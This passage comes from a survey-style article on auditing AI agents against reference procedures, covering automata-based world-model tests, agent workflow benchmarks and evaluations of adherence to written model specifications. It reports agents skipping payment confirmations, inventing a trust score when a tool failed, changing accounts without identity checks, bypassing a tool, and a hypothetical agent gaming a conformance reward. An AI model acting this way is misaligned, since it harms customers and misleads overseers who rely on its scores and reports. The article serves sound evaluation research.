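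An auditor could apply the compression test to the refund agent by taking two conversations that both reduce to v-l, one with a patient customer and one with an impatient customer, and comparing the probabilities of the agent's next actions. If the probabilities differ, the five letters leave out something that affects the agent's choice. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, define a version with two tolerances. A model (ε, δ)-matches an automaton if its behavior differs by at most ε after histories that lead to the same state, and by at least δ after histories that lead to different states, on continuations the automaton treats differently. These tolerances suit an auditor better than a fixed cut-off of 0.01, because skipping confirmation in 0.9 percent of cases could still be too often.

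### What the compression test measured

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, concluded instead that the random-walk taxi model has a faithful map and uses it. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they edited this activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the model output the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of trials.

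Most of its illegal turns occur because it loses track of where it is on that map. The internal signal for the current intersection weakens, especially on long rides that are still far from their destination, and signals for other intersections interfere with it. Such situations were very rare in training.

This also changes the meaning of the compression score, which largely measured how difficult the rest of the ride was. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the model placed both histories at the correct intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the histories the same lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. Artificially strengthening the correct position signal raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, which still left many failures.

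The correction applies only to the random-walk model. The researchers could read only 13 percent of intersections to the same standard in the model trained on shortest paths, and 17 percent in the one trained on noisy shortest paths, so the original verdict on those models seems right. An illegal turn departs from the reference whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy, which here might be more training on long rides. Reports of a compression score should include the length and difficulty of the continuations, because two scores may not be comparable without them.

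Other researchers have used the taxi tests to compare training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reports better results on every measure. When Beckmann and colleagues tried this method, compression rose only slightly, from 0.523 to 0.556. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), predicting several turns at once improved compression but slightly reduced distinction precision, which is another reason to report both measures.

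*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and other researchers, proposes a test that repeatedly fits a model to small synthetic datasets and checks whether the functions it learns respect the states of the reference. The test doesn't depend on continuations, but it requires permission to retrain the model, which an outside auditor will often lack.

### Searching for illegal chess moves

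*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) criticizes the 0.01 cut-off as arbitrary, since the results may depend on it. The paper tests only whether a model is sound, meaning that it picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. Soundness is a form of trace inclusion, and a single illegal move disproves it.

The researchers trained 24 chess models. Those trained on the largest datasets played legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time in test games. The researchers then started games from 1,000 openings against an adversary playing white, which always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Every model made an illegal move in at least one of these games, so none of them was sound.

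The results for a model trained on 10 million random games show how much depends on the opponent:

| How white chooses its moves | Games in which the model makes an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The legal move the model considers most likely | 17 percent |
| The legal move the model considers least likely | 52 percent |
| A random legal move | 67 percent |
| The legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97 percent |

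Vafa and colleagues created their adversarial detours by choosing the least likely move, but here that method was weaker than playing at random. A model trained on 16 million human games looked much safer, making an illegal move in just under 40 percent of games against the strongest adversary, but the rate rose to 86 percent when games began with 60 random legal moves. The model had apparently learned to stay within familiar games. Testing the refund agent only with typical customers could give the same false reassurance.

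Balogh and Jelasity also tried to read the board position from the models' internal activity. The position they read had little influence on the moves of most models, which seems to contradict the taxi results. However, Beckmann and colleagues found that the method of reading a position matters. In the taxi model, edits based on an ordinary linear probe succeeded at most 59 percent of the time, while edits based on average activity succeeded 93 percent. The chess models may therefore use the board position in a form that the probes missed.

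### Learning a language model's probabilities by query

A language model assigns probabilities, so an automaton that just accepts or rejects strings can describe it only in part. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends the Myhill-Nerode idea to such models. Roughly, two histories are equivalent if the model gives the same next-symbol probabilities after both, and still does when the same symbols are added to both. If there are finitely many equivalence classes, the paper's query algorithm finds the corresponding automaton.

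Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues applied a related algorithm to GPT-2 in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024), using a second automaton to restrict which symbols the model could produce. In one experiment, GPT-2 could write only decimal numbers, digit by digit. After running the learning algorithm for 30 seconds, the researchers drew 10,000 numbers each from the inferred automaton and GPT-2, and found no significant difference between the distributions they compared (p-values from 0.49 to 0.86). With samples this large, any remaining difference in those distributions is probably small. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the first digits still matched, but finer comparisons showed clear differences.

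The way words were encoded also affected the result. The two most likely completions of "The man was trained in" were medicine and engineering under one encoding, but art and math under another that differed only in how it handled a space before each word. An auditor who infers a model through queries should therefore use exactly the same encoding as the deployed system.

### What queries add to a log

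A tester can choose which queries to make, unlike someone who has only a log. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) notes that finite automata are hard to learn from random labeled examples, but that queries make the problem manageable. Queries help because the tester can look for counterexamples wherever the current model might be wrong, as Weiss and colleagues did with the email network.

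Queries also let a tester reach rare states. Suppose one customer in 10,000 claims to be the shop's manager. A log would need about 3 million runs to include 300 such conversations, but a tester could write 300 in a day. If the agent asked for confirmation before every refund in those conversations, the tester could conclude that it probably skips confirmation in less than about 1 percent of such cases. The tester would still need the log to estimate how often customers make this claim.

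The drawback is the number of runs required. If the refund agent's answers are partly random, a tester might need 300 runs for each of the 155 table entries, or 46,500 in total. Access to probabilities would reduce this number. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) shows how to learn an automaton from the probabilities of whole strings alone, but many deployed services don't provide even those. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) describes thousands of queries as impractical for an agent that operates live software, and instead learns from 2 to 10 recorded runs. Running the agent in a copy of its environment would partly avoid this problem if the copy is realistic.

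### Comparing trained policies

Differential testing compares two systems, which is useful when nobody has written a full reference model. Researchers in Graz, including Martin Tappler and Bernhard Aichernig, have applied it to policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler and Muškardin, 2023) describes how to build the necessary models. The method groups similar situations from an agent's recorded runs, infers a Markov decision process over these groups, and collects further runs to improve it.

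The researchers checked the inferred models by using them to compute new policies for standard control tasks. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the resulting policy earned rewards similar to or higher than those of policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. The test is demanding because a policy computed from a badly wrong model would probably crash the spacecraft. A 2024 version of the paper with the same title used the inferred models to select tests for pairs of agents and found significant differences in how often the agents failed.

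Testers can also look for dangerous situations directly. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues searched for a successful way through levels of Super Mario Bros. The points where the search had to backtrack marked dangerous situations, and they started their safety tests near these points.

Differential testing can't detect a fault that both agents share. If two refund agents skip confirmation equally often, the comparison shows no difference. Some methods also require more predictable behavior than language models usually show. *Learning from the Test* (2026) needs no access to an agent's internals, but assumes the agent and its environment are both deterministic. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, 2022) starts with the same assumption when assessing agents that have drifted from an earlier known model. If an agent's choices are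 partly random, a single difference between two runs may be due to chance, so the tester has to compare rates over many runs.

### Planting known faults

The most direct way to check a conformance measure is to plant a known fault and see whether the measure detects it. *Automata from Agent Traces* did this with its single-step deletions. But the resulting detection rate applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

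In the taxi experiments, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate at which the random-walk model made errors. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map from the model's own routes. They concluded that the model wasn't just making occasional errors on a correct map. But their planted errors were equally likely everywhere, and Beckmann and colleagues later found that the model's errors were concentrated in difficult rides. So the control ruled out scattered errors on a correct map, but not clustered ones.

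Beckmann and colleagues planted a fault closer to the real one by weakening the position signal and adding noise at points where the model's estimate of its position was correct. This caused illegal turns, which supports their explanation better than a correlation would.

An auditor of the refund agent would face the same choice. If the planted fault makes the agent skip confirmation at random in 4 percent of refunds, 100 test refunds will contain at least one skip about 98 percent of the time. If the fault occurs only with impatient customers and the test includes none, no skip will appear, even though both faults could have the same overall rate in real use.

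### The limits of closed references

These references are closed, meaning they have a fixed set of possible steps and complete rules. Every sequence of chess moves is either legal or illegal, and no one needs to interpret the rules. The taxi reference has about 21 million states, one for each combination of location and destination, but a single street map determines them all. By contrast, a refund agent's customers can type anything, and its written procedure will not cover every case. The experiments therefore can't show how well a measure works when people disagree about what the reference allows.

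*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the theory to probabilistic systems whose state is partly hidden. It treats two histories as equivalent if no tester with limited memory can tell them apart within a fixed number of steps. This is a more realistic standard for an audit, but it still requires a suitable formal model of the system.

The neural networks also differed from deployed agents. The researchers trained most of them from scratch on a single task, and the largest taxi models had 1.5 billion parameters. A language-model agent usually receives its procedure as written instructions, and it may misread them or a customer may persuade it to ignore them. The taxi models had no written instructions, so their error rates don't measure how often agents fail in these ways.

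Finally, these experiments don't test the abstraction function. In chess notation, "e2e4" identifies the move completely, but the refund log may contain a c when no real confirmation took place. A measure that detects every illegal chess move would still miss this error.

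## Studies of language-model agents against prescribed workflows

Unlike chess, payment and refund procedures don't have a complete set of rules. Researchers who test language-model agents on them must therefore first decide which path counts as correct, and their results depend heavily on that decision.

### A skipped confirmation in a payment system

In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) tested a payment system in which several language-model agents hand control to one another. All three work at Singapore Management University, and Huang also works at Mastercard. They used 1,000 requests: 250 each to register a card, show saved cards and make a payment, plus 250 irrelevant ones that the system should reject. Each of 18 language models handled every request five times, for a total of 90,000 runs.

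Their measure treats each handoff between consecutive agents in a run as a transition and compares the observed transitions with the expected ones. Transition recall (R) is the share of expected transitions that occurred, and transition precision (P) is the share of observed transitions that were expected. The score for a run, which they call the Agentic Success Rate, is 2RP/(R + P).

A payment should take 10 transitions, including a detour in which an agent asks the customer to confirm. Some runs skipped this detour and took only 8. Their recall was 8/10 and their precision 8/8, which gives a score of 1.6/1.8, or 88.9 percent. An alignment would show the skipped transitions as model-only moves.

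The success rate did not reflect this because the payments went through. An older handoff score also stayed at 100 percent, presumably because the skipped transitions also occur elsewhere in the run and the score does not count repeats.

The new score counts repeated transitions but still only partly reflects their order. Suppose a supervisor (S) hands control to a confirmation agent (C), takes it back, and then does the same with a payment agent (P). The correct run is S-C-S-P-S. If the system pays first and asks for confirmation afterwards, the run is S-P-S-C-S. This run contains the same four transitions, so it also scores 100 percent.

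### How often the models skipped it

The paper's main claim is that 10 of the 18 models "systematically skip" the confirmation. Its most prominent example, GPT-4.1, completed all 1,250 payment runs successfully and scored 99.96 percent. A run that skips the confirmation loses 11.1 points, so an average gap of 0.04 points means the model skipped it in four or five runs. The smallest gap, 0.01 points, corresponds to one run.

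The published scores allow a similar estimate for the other models, if the shortcut explains all the gaps, as Huang and colleagues report:

| Model | Successful payments out of 1,250 | Average score (percent) | Successful payments without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and seven others | 1,250 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,250 | 99.99 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,250 | 99.97 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,250 | 99.97 | 3 |
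| GPT-4.1 | 1,250 | 99.96 | 4 or 5 |
| Magistral-24B | 1,184 | 93.88 | at least about 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 666 | 47.83 | at least about 610 |

The last two counts are minimums, calculated on the assumption that failed payments scored zero. If failed payments earned partial credit, more of the successful ones must have skipped the confirmation.

The average therefore hides a large difference between models. Qwen2.5-7B skipped the confirmation in more than nine out of ten successful payments, while GPT-4.1 skipped it in about 0.4 percent of payments. Qwen2.5-7B's gap between success rate and score is still only 5.45 points, because a run without confirmation scores 88.9 percent.

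Huang and colleagues call the behavior systematic because every hidden deviation followed the same shortcut, which they link to direct requests such as "Process my payment". The shared shortcut does not show that the deviations were frequent. It is also partly a result of selection, because a deviation counted as hidden only if the payment succeeded and the older handoff score was perfect, and few paths meet both conditions.

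The repeats are also evidence that the wording of a request doesn't determine whether a model takes the shortcut. Qwen2.5-32B took it only once in five repeats and followed the full procedure on the same request the other four times. GPT-4.1's number of skips also varied between repeats. The wording may raise the chance of a skip, but the paper doesn't report how often models skipped the confirmation after direct requests and after other ones.

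The models with the eight perfect scores may still sometimes skip the confirmation. By the 3/n rule, no skips in 1,250 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.24 percent. The results are also only weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-4.1. If the two models skipped equally often, four skips would all fall to GPT-4.1 one time in 16, and five would do so one time in 32. A rate of 0.4 percent could still be unacceptable, since it would mean 4,000 unconfirmed payments in every million.

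Huang and colleagues used the score to find problems in their system, then rewrote prompts and added fixed routing rules. One rule blocks the payment review if the shopping cart is empty. The success rate of Llama 3.1-8B rose by an average of 67.9 points across the four kinds of request. They changed prompts and rules together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to this large gain. They leave changing the system to enforce the confirmation for later work. For a step this important, code that blocks payment without a confirmation would be more dependable than a better prompt.

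### Deviations in a simulated coffee shop

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP, used standard process-mining techniques to look for deviations. The researchers built a simulated coffee shop in which four GPT-4.1 agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. Their event format records each prompt, model call, tool call and handoff, along with its cost and any reasoning the model provides. Existing process-mining software can read the logs.

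Eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants, enterprise architects and managers, used the agents for an hour in a workshop and produced 371 traces. The researchers deliberately induced some failures, including hallucinations and loops. They compared traces with the specification and found that the order agent had omitted the step that calculates the total. The barista agent had skipped its estimate of the preparation time and then remade an order, although the specification didn't call for a remake. In one group of similar orders, the barista agent made the estimate in 13 cases and left it out in 4.

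None of the data comes from production, and the researchers induced the failures, so the traces don't show how often such deviations occur in a real business. The study does show that ordinary process-mining tools can find these deviations once the log has the right fields.

Its format also treats each conversation as one case. If a customer of the refund agent asked for a second refund in the same conversation, the log would show v-l-c-r-l-c-r. The refund reference would reject this trace even if the agent had handled both requests properly. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet split a conversation when the topic changes.

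After exploring the results on dashboards, 78 percent of the 18 practitioners chose the comparison of process variants as one of the most valuable insights, while 44 percent chose compliance. They may have wanted to see what agents do before deciding which rules to enforce. Most (83 percent) reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. These are first impressions from a guided session, and 11 of the practitioners had little or no experience with AI. The study didn't test whether the dashboards helped people find deviations more accurately than reading the transcripts would.

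### How benchmarks set the expected path

#### One correct sequence per conversation

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) avoids disputes about the correct path by giving each test only one. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, describes a customer-service procedure as a graph of tasks, with conditions that determine which task comes next. A language model drafted ten graphs. Five contact-center workers reviewed them and unanimously approved four, of which the benchmark uses three. For each path through a graph, the researchers set the tools' outputs in advance so that a conforming agent must follow that path.

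A conversation scores 0 if any tool call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of tool parameters that the agent filled in correctly.

Across 703 conversations, GPT-4o averaged 0.564 when its prompt contained the whole procedure, and 0.717 when a controlling program showed it one task at a time. The difference came entirely from conversations in which something went wrong:

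| Conversation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

An audit of only smooth conversations would have found no difference between the two designs. The scores are weak evidence about current agents, because all four models in the study date from 2024. The simulated customer, another language model, may also have caused some of the low scores. It sometimes invented information or ended the conversation early, and strict scoring then penalizes the agent.

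#### The right final answer

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, from content moderation to classifying dangerous goods. The first version has 1,811 tasks based on ten written procedures. The agent receives the procedure and a set of tools, but the score depends only on whether its final answer is correct.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 succeeded on 27 percent of tasks with one agent design and 48 percent with another. Outcome scores can miss some of the failures found in the agents' logs. For example, when a tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, an agent made up a number between 0 and 100. The task would still count as a success if that number happened to lead to the right decision.

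*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) quotes later results of 72.4 percent for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The benchmark had grown since the earlier results, so the increase doesn't measure progress exactly.

#### At least half the expected tools

Schabert and Peters used tasks from SOP-Bench to measure how many correct answers came from agents that had followed the procedure. They ran 15,475 trials on 13 procedures with four open-weight models. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the agent to report that it had finished. They counted a trial as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

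When the prompt contained the whole procedure for checking the identity of businesses, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from non-adherent runs. When the server released the steps one by one, the share fell to between 0 and 8 percent. The paper describes these runs as using none of the prescribed tools, but it defines non-adherent runs as those that used fewer than half.

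This procedure was an extreme case. Across the 12 procedures for which the researchers could measure adherence, correct answers from non-adherent runs made up only 2.1 to 4.5 percent of all trials. The next table shows the effect of step-by-step delivery on those 12 procedures:

| Model | Adherent runs | Runs both adherent and correct | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 → 95 percent | 61.0 → 67.5 percent | +2.3 points |
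| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 → 97 percent | 78.6 → 79.0 percent | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92 → 99 percent | 84.8 → 82.0 percent | −2.9 points for adherent runs, −4.7 overall |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 → 99 percent | 85.5 → 83.8 percent | −3.8 points |

The smallest model benefited most. The larger ones followed the procedure more often but gave slightly fewer correct answers. The adherence results depend heavily on the threshold of one half. If a run had to use every expected tool to count as adherent, step-by-step delivery would lower adherence from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi K2.5.

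Schabert and Peters tried to settle the question by determining which tools each task required. SOP-Bench doesn't list them, so they inferred the list from correct runs. Step-by-step delivery looked worse when the list came from runs with the whole procedure in the prompt, and whole-procedure delivery looked worse by a similar amount when it came from step-by-step runs. They conclude that the benchmark can't be used to answer the question for the larger models. Their results are clear evidence that the choice of reference can determine which system appears to conform.

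#### The same refund under each score

The refund agent makes the difference between these scores easier to see. Suppose that v-l-c-r is the only expected path, that each letter stands for both a tool call and an agent that receives control, and that all parameters are correct:

| Trace | Transition score | All-or-nothing score | Share of expected tools used |
|---|---|---|---|
| v-l-c-r, the expected path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
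| v-l-l-c-r, with a repeated lookup | 0.86 | 0 | 1 |
| v-l-r, without confirmation | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 |
| l-v-c-r, with two steps swapped | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| l-r, with neither identity check nor confirmation | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

All five runs, even the last, would count as adherent under the threshold of one half. The all-or-nothing score penalizes the harmless second lookup as much as a refund to an unverified customer. The transition score distinguishes them, but, like alignment, it gives the swapped run a lower score than the run with the unconfirmed refund.

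#### Rules extracted from the agent's instructions

AgentPex, the rule-extraction tool by Sharma and colleagues, also predicts which tool calls a customer's request should lead to and what the final state should be. It scores each run against both the rules and these predictions. This costs about two cents and takes 139 seconds per run.

The study covered 424 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Their overall scores were similar, at 57.6, 62.6 and 62.9 out of 100. On rules about the order of steps, o4-mini scored 80.6, compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. But only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity, which it did seven times. Choosing an agent by its average step-order score would therefore have meant choosing the model with the most serious violation.

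These process scores were only loosely related to success. In random pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run scored lower on the rules for the agent's responses about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The loose relationship may not be a flaw, since a process score that always agreed with the outcome would add no information.

The extracted rules can also be wrong or overlap. Human reviewers checked one rule from each of ten sets and found nine fully supported by the prompt. The tenth left out a condition limiting when it applied, which could make AgentPex report a violation where the prompt allows an exception. Sharma and colleagues point out that one mistake can break rules in two categories, so the agent loses points twice.

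### When a departure may be the better solution

Many procedures have more than one correct path. Schabert and Peters allow for this by varying the expected tools with the task. For two branching procedures where the answer didn't reveal the correct branch, they expected the tools that appeared in most correct runs of that task. This avoids penalizing a common alternative, but it can turn a common shortcut into the standard. If most of the refund agent's successful runs skipped confirmation, c would no longer be expected. When Schabert and Peters left out these two procedures, the gain in adherent correct answers rose from 6.5 to 8.8 points for Ministral and from 0.4 to 5.0 for DeepSeek.

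It is safer to write the permitted alternatives into the reference model. If a customer's opening message can count as confirmation, the log should record it as a separate step that allows the refund. People should decide on these exceptions before the audit, because almost any violation can look reasonable once they know the outcome was good.

Some departures break an explicit rule but seem harmless. In one run, the agent was required to use a calculator tool but added $248 and $259 itself and got the right answer. Because such behavior saves time, Sharma and colleagues discuss whether it is a feature or a bug. They suggest that developers mark which instructions are mandatory and which are advisory.

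Whether a correct result excuses a skipped step should depend on the step's purpose. A calculator is used to get the right total, which an auditor can check afterwards. A confirmation gives the customer a chance to object before any money moves, so a correct payment doesn't make up for skipping it. A customer who says "Process my payment" has asked to pay, but may not have seen the final amount. Huang and colleagues add that a skipped confirmation leaves a gap in the audit trail.

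Following the procedure can also produce the wrong answer. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task because its barcode tool was faulty. The tool determined whether a barcode matched by checking if the order number was even, and its result contradicted the correct answer in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that followed the procedure perfectly could therefore score at most 58.7 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45 percent when it followed the steps faithfully, and 57 percent when it had the whole procedure in its prompt and bypassed the tool by reading the barcode result directly from the task data.

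A success rate would favor the agent that bypassed the tool, and a conformance score would favor the one that used it, but neither would show that the real problem was the tool. The shortcut wasn't a better procedure in general, because it worked only where the answer was already in the data. A good human worker would have reported the fault, and a reference model for agents could include a step for doing so.

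Strict procedures can also make hard cases harder. In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth studied an agent that answered questions from a database of semiconductor companies. The agent often queried the database before exploring how the data were organized. When they added a description of allowed and forbidden actions to its prompt, the share of premature queries fell from 10 to 5 percent.

The agent's answers improved on easier questions but not on the hardest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 for questions that required one link in the data and from 0.16 to 0.26 for those that required three. For questions that required four links, it fell from 0.20 to 0.16. Dorsch and colleagues attribute the drop to more rigid behavior. This is plausible, but there were only 69 questions across all four levels, so the drop may be due to chance.

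Schabert and Peters found larger effects. On a task about detecting fake web traffic, where the agents had often ignored the procedure, step-by-step delivery raised the rate of adherent correct answers by an average of 39.8 points across the four models. On a video-classification task with many branches, it lowered the rate by 21.6 points. Schabert and Peters attribute this drop to the agent's inability to look ahead.

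Vu and colleagues argue that some variation is normal for agents, and that organizations need to distinguish useful adaptation from non-compliant drift. Their log isn't enough to make that distinction, because it records that the barista agent left out a time estimate in 4 of 17 similar orders, but not whether anyone needed the estimate. The shop could find out by running similar orders with and without the estimate and comparing the results. For steps that protect the customer, such as confirmation, the comparison would have to include complaints and mistaken payments as well as task success.

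### Training a model on a conformance score

A conformance score can also serve as a reward during training. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* does this for mathematical problems. A language model labels each step of a solution with one of 20 activities, such as "Apply Theorem" or "Check Validity". The method then compares the solution with one by a stronger teacher model, using the reversed alignment described earlier. The reward combines fitness and precision, and the training algorithm adds it to the usual rewards for a correct answer and proper formatting.

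After 240 training steps, the effect on Qwen2.5-7B depended on the training algorithm. These are average scores on five tests:

| Training algorithm | Without conformance reward | With conformance reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 |

The paper gives the last average as 32.5, but the five scores it lists average 30.7. More than half of the GSPO gain comes from one Korean exam, where the score rose from 16.7 to 53.3. The model averaged 19.4 before training, and GSPO without the conformance reward lowered that average. The reward seems to help with some algorithms, but how much is uncertain.

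The conformance score and the share of correct answers both rose steadily in longer training runs. Before any such training, correct solutions by four models had scored higher for conformance than incorrect ones, so the score contained some information about quality. But once a model is trained to raise the score, a higher score may mean either that its reasoning has improved or that it has learned what raises the score.

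The paper's tests show that a language model adapts closely to the measure it is rewarded on. Solutions became longer when the researchers rewarded only fitness and shorter when they rewarded only precision. Fitness is higher if the process model inferred from the solution can replay the teacher's steps, so more steps and greater variety help. Rewarding both measures balances these tendencies, but the language model can still raise one by lowering the other. In one example, fitness was 0.78 without the reward and 0.54 with it, while precision rose from 0.20 to 0.67. The combined score rose from 0.32 to 0.60 even though the solution matched fewer of the teacher's steps.

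The quality of the teacher mattered surprisingly little. When a teacher that solved 68 percent of the training problems replaced one that solved 94 percent, the student's score fell from 20.6 to 17.3 on one test and from 19.7 to 15.4 on another. The researchers conclude that the structure of the reasoning remains useful even when the answer is wrong. Another possibility is that the reward mainly teaches a general pattern of planning, calculating and checking. That may be enough for mathematics, but a refund procedure requires particular steps.

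The researchers suggest applying their method to prescribed procedures such as loan assessment, using a reference written by people in place of a teacher. If the shop trained its refund agent this way, the agent could earn the full reward by asking "Shall I go ahead?" and paying the refund in the same message, as long as the abstraction function recorded the question as c. Its fitness would reach 1 even though customers still had no chance to refuse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems try to maximize it.

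An auditor would therefore need a check that wasn't used in training. People could read a random sample of full transcripts and judge whether the customer agreed before the payment. If the conformance score rises during training but the rate of genuine confirmations doesn't, the agent has learned to get steps labeled as confirmations without getting the customer's agreement. A second language model could relabel the runs more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

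A weaker form of this problem arises when people use a score to improve prompts or procedures. Huang and colleagues used their transition score to revise the payment system and do not describe a separate set of requests for making those revisions. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that they corrected some procedures after pilot runs on the tasks they later used for evaluation. Some of the high scores in both studies may therefore reflect adjustments to those tasks. Testing the finished systems on new requests would show how much of the improvement carries over.

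## Written behavior specifications and deployed services

For a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the reference is a document in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. OpenAI calls its document "our formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but "formal" here means only "official". The Model Spec has rules about honesty, dangerous requests, tone and whose instructions come first, but it has no states or list of steps, and it applies to open conversation on any subject.

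### From rules to scores

Evaluators usually split a behavior specification into separate rules, write prompts that test each rule, and have a language model grade the answers. AgentPex works similarly, but it starts from instructions for one job, while behavior specifications cover almost anything a user might ask.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose in *SpecEval* that, at minimum, a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when a model from the same developer grades its answers. They call this three-way consistency because the specification, the answers and the grades must all agree.

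The researchers tested 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 that Google wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. For each rule, a language model proposed situations and turned them into prompts, and a grader's scores guided the next round. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, or 2,360 in all, chosen from across the grader's scale to get both good and bad answers. The resulting percentages therefore reflect this deliberate mix, and the failure rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

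Three-way consistency was 81.6 percent for Anthropic, 75.9 percent for OpenAI and 64.0 percent for Google. The scores changed little when graders from all three companies judged the answers, so leniency toward a company's own model doesn't explain the ranking. But each company's models were tested against a different document. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, notes that it is unclear whether Sparrow's rules still apply to Google's models, so Google's low score may mean little. GPT-4.1 also wrote, answered and graded the trial prompts for all three documents, so the final set may be unusually good at finding GPT-4.1's weaknesses.

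The scores for single rules are very rough. As with the refund agent's 20 clean runs, a model that passes all 20 prompts for a rule could still break that rule on up to 14 percent of similar prompts.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own evaluation, published in March 2026. Its 596 prompts cover 225 clauses, so most clauses have only two or three prompts. Each prompt comes with a short note on what counts as compliance. In one example, a developer has restricted a bot to replying with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so a reply complies only if it contains one haiku.

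The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the note, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. The median reduces random variation but can't correct a misreading that the grader repeats every time.

| Model | Answers that comply |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 percent |
| o3 | 80 percent |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82 percent |
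| GPT-5 Thinking | 89 percent |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87 percent |

The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is far larger than chance would produce, although the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained GPT-4o. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 prompts and could easily be chance. The top-scoring model also did the grading, and it may well interpret a vague rule the same way when it answers as when it grades.

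Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. An answer in the wrong tone counts as much as a dangerous one, so the average has the same weakness as alignment fitness. The prompts are also simple, everyday and text-only. OpenAI tests agents and images with other, internal evaluations.

Anthropic uses longer conversations. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of the method, a language model acting as an investigator receives 40 areas in which the constitution requires more specific behavior than a generally well-behaved model would show by default. The investigator builds situations that force a choice between the specific behavior and the default, and a grader scores the transcript on 15 dimensions from −3 to +3. This is a good design because, like a perfect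 fit to the flower model, a pass that any polite model would get is no evidence that a model follows this particular document.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution. In its assessment of Sonnet 5, a model from a less capable class, Anthropic reports that the model improved on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

### Checking the graders against people

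A grader's scores are only as good as its agreement with careful human readers, who don't always agree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree.

For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, six people judged whether answers contained a given violation. They agreed with the model grader 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71) and with each other 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76). On this task, replacing a person with the grader would change the results only slightly.

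Questions of degree are harder to grade. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 answers on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. They gave the same score to only 56 percent of the answers (kappa 0.43), but were within one point of each other on 95 percent. GPT-4.1, the grader, matched one student exactly on 80 percent of the answers and the other on 62 percent. The main limit here is the disagreement between the students, since no grader could have matched both much more closely.

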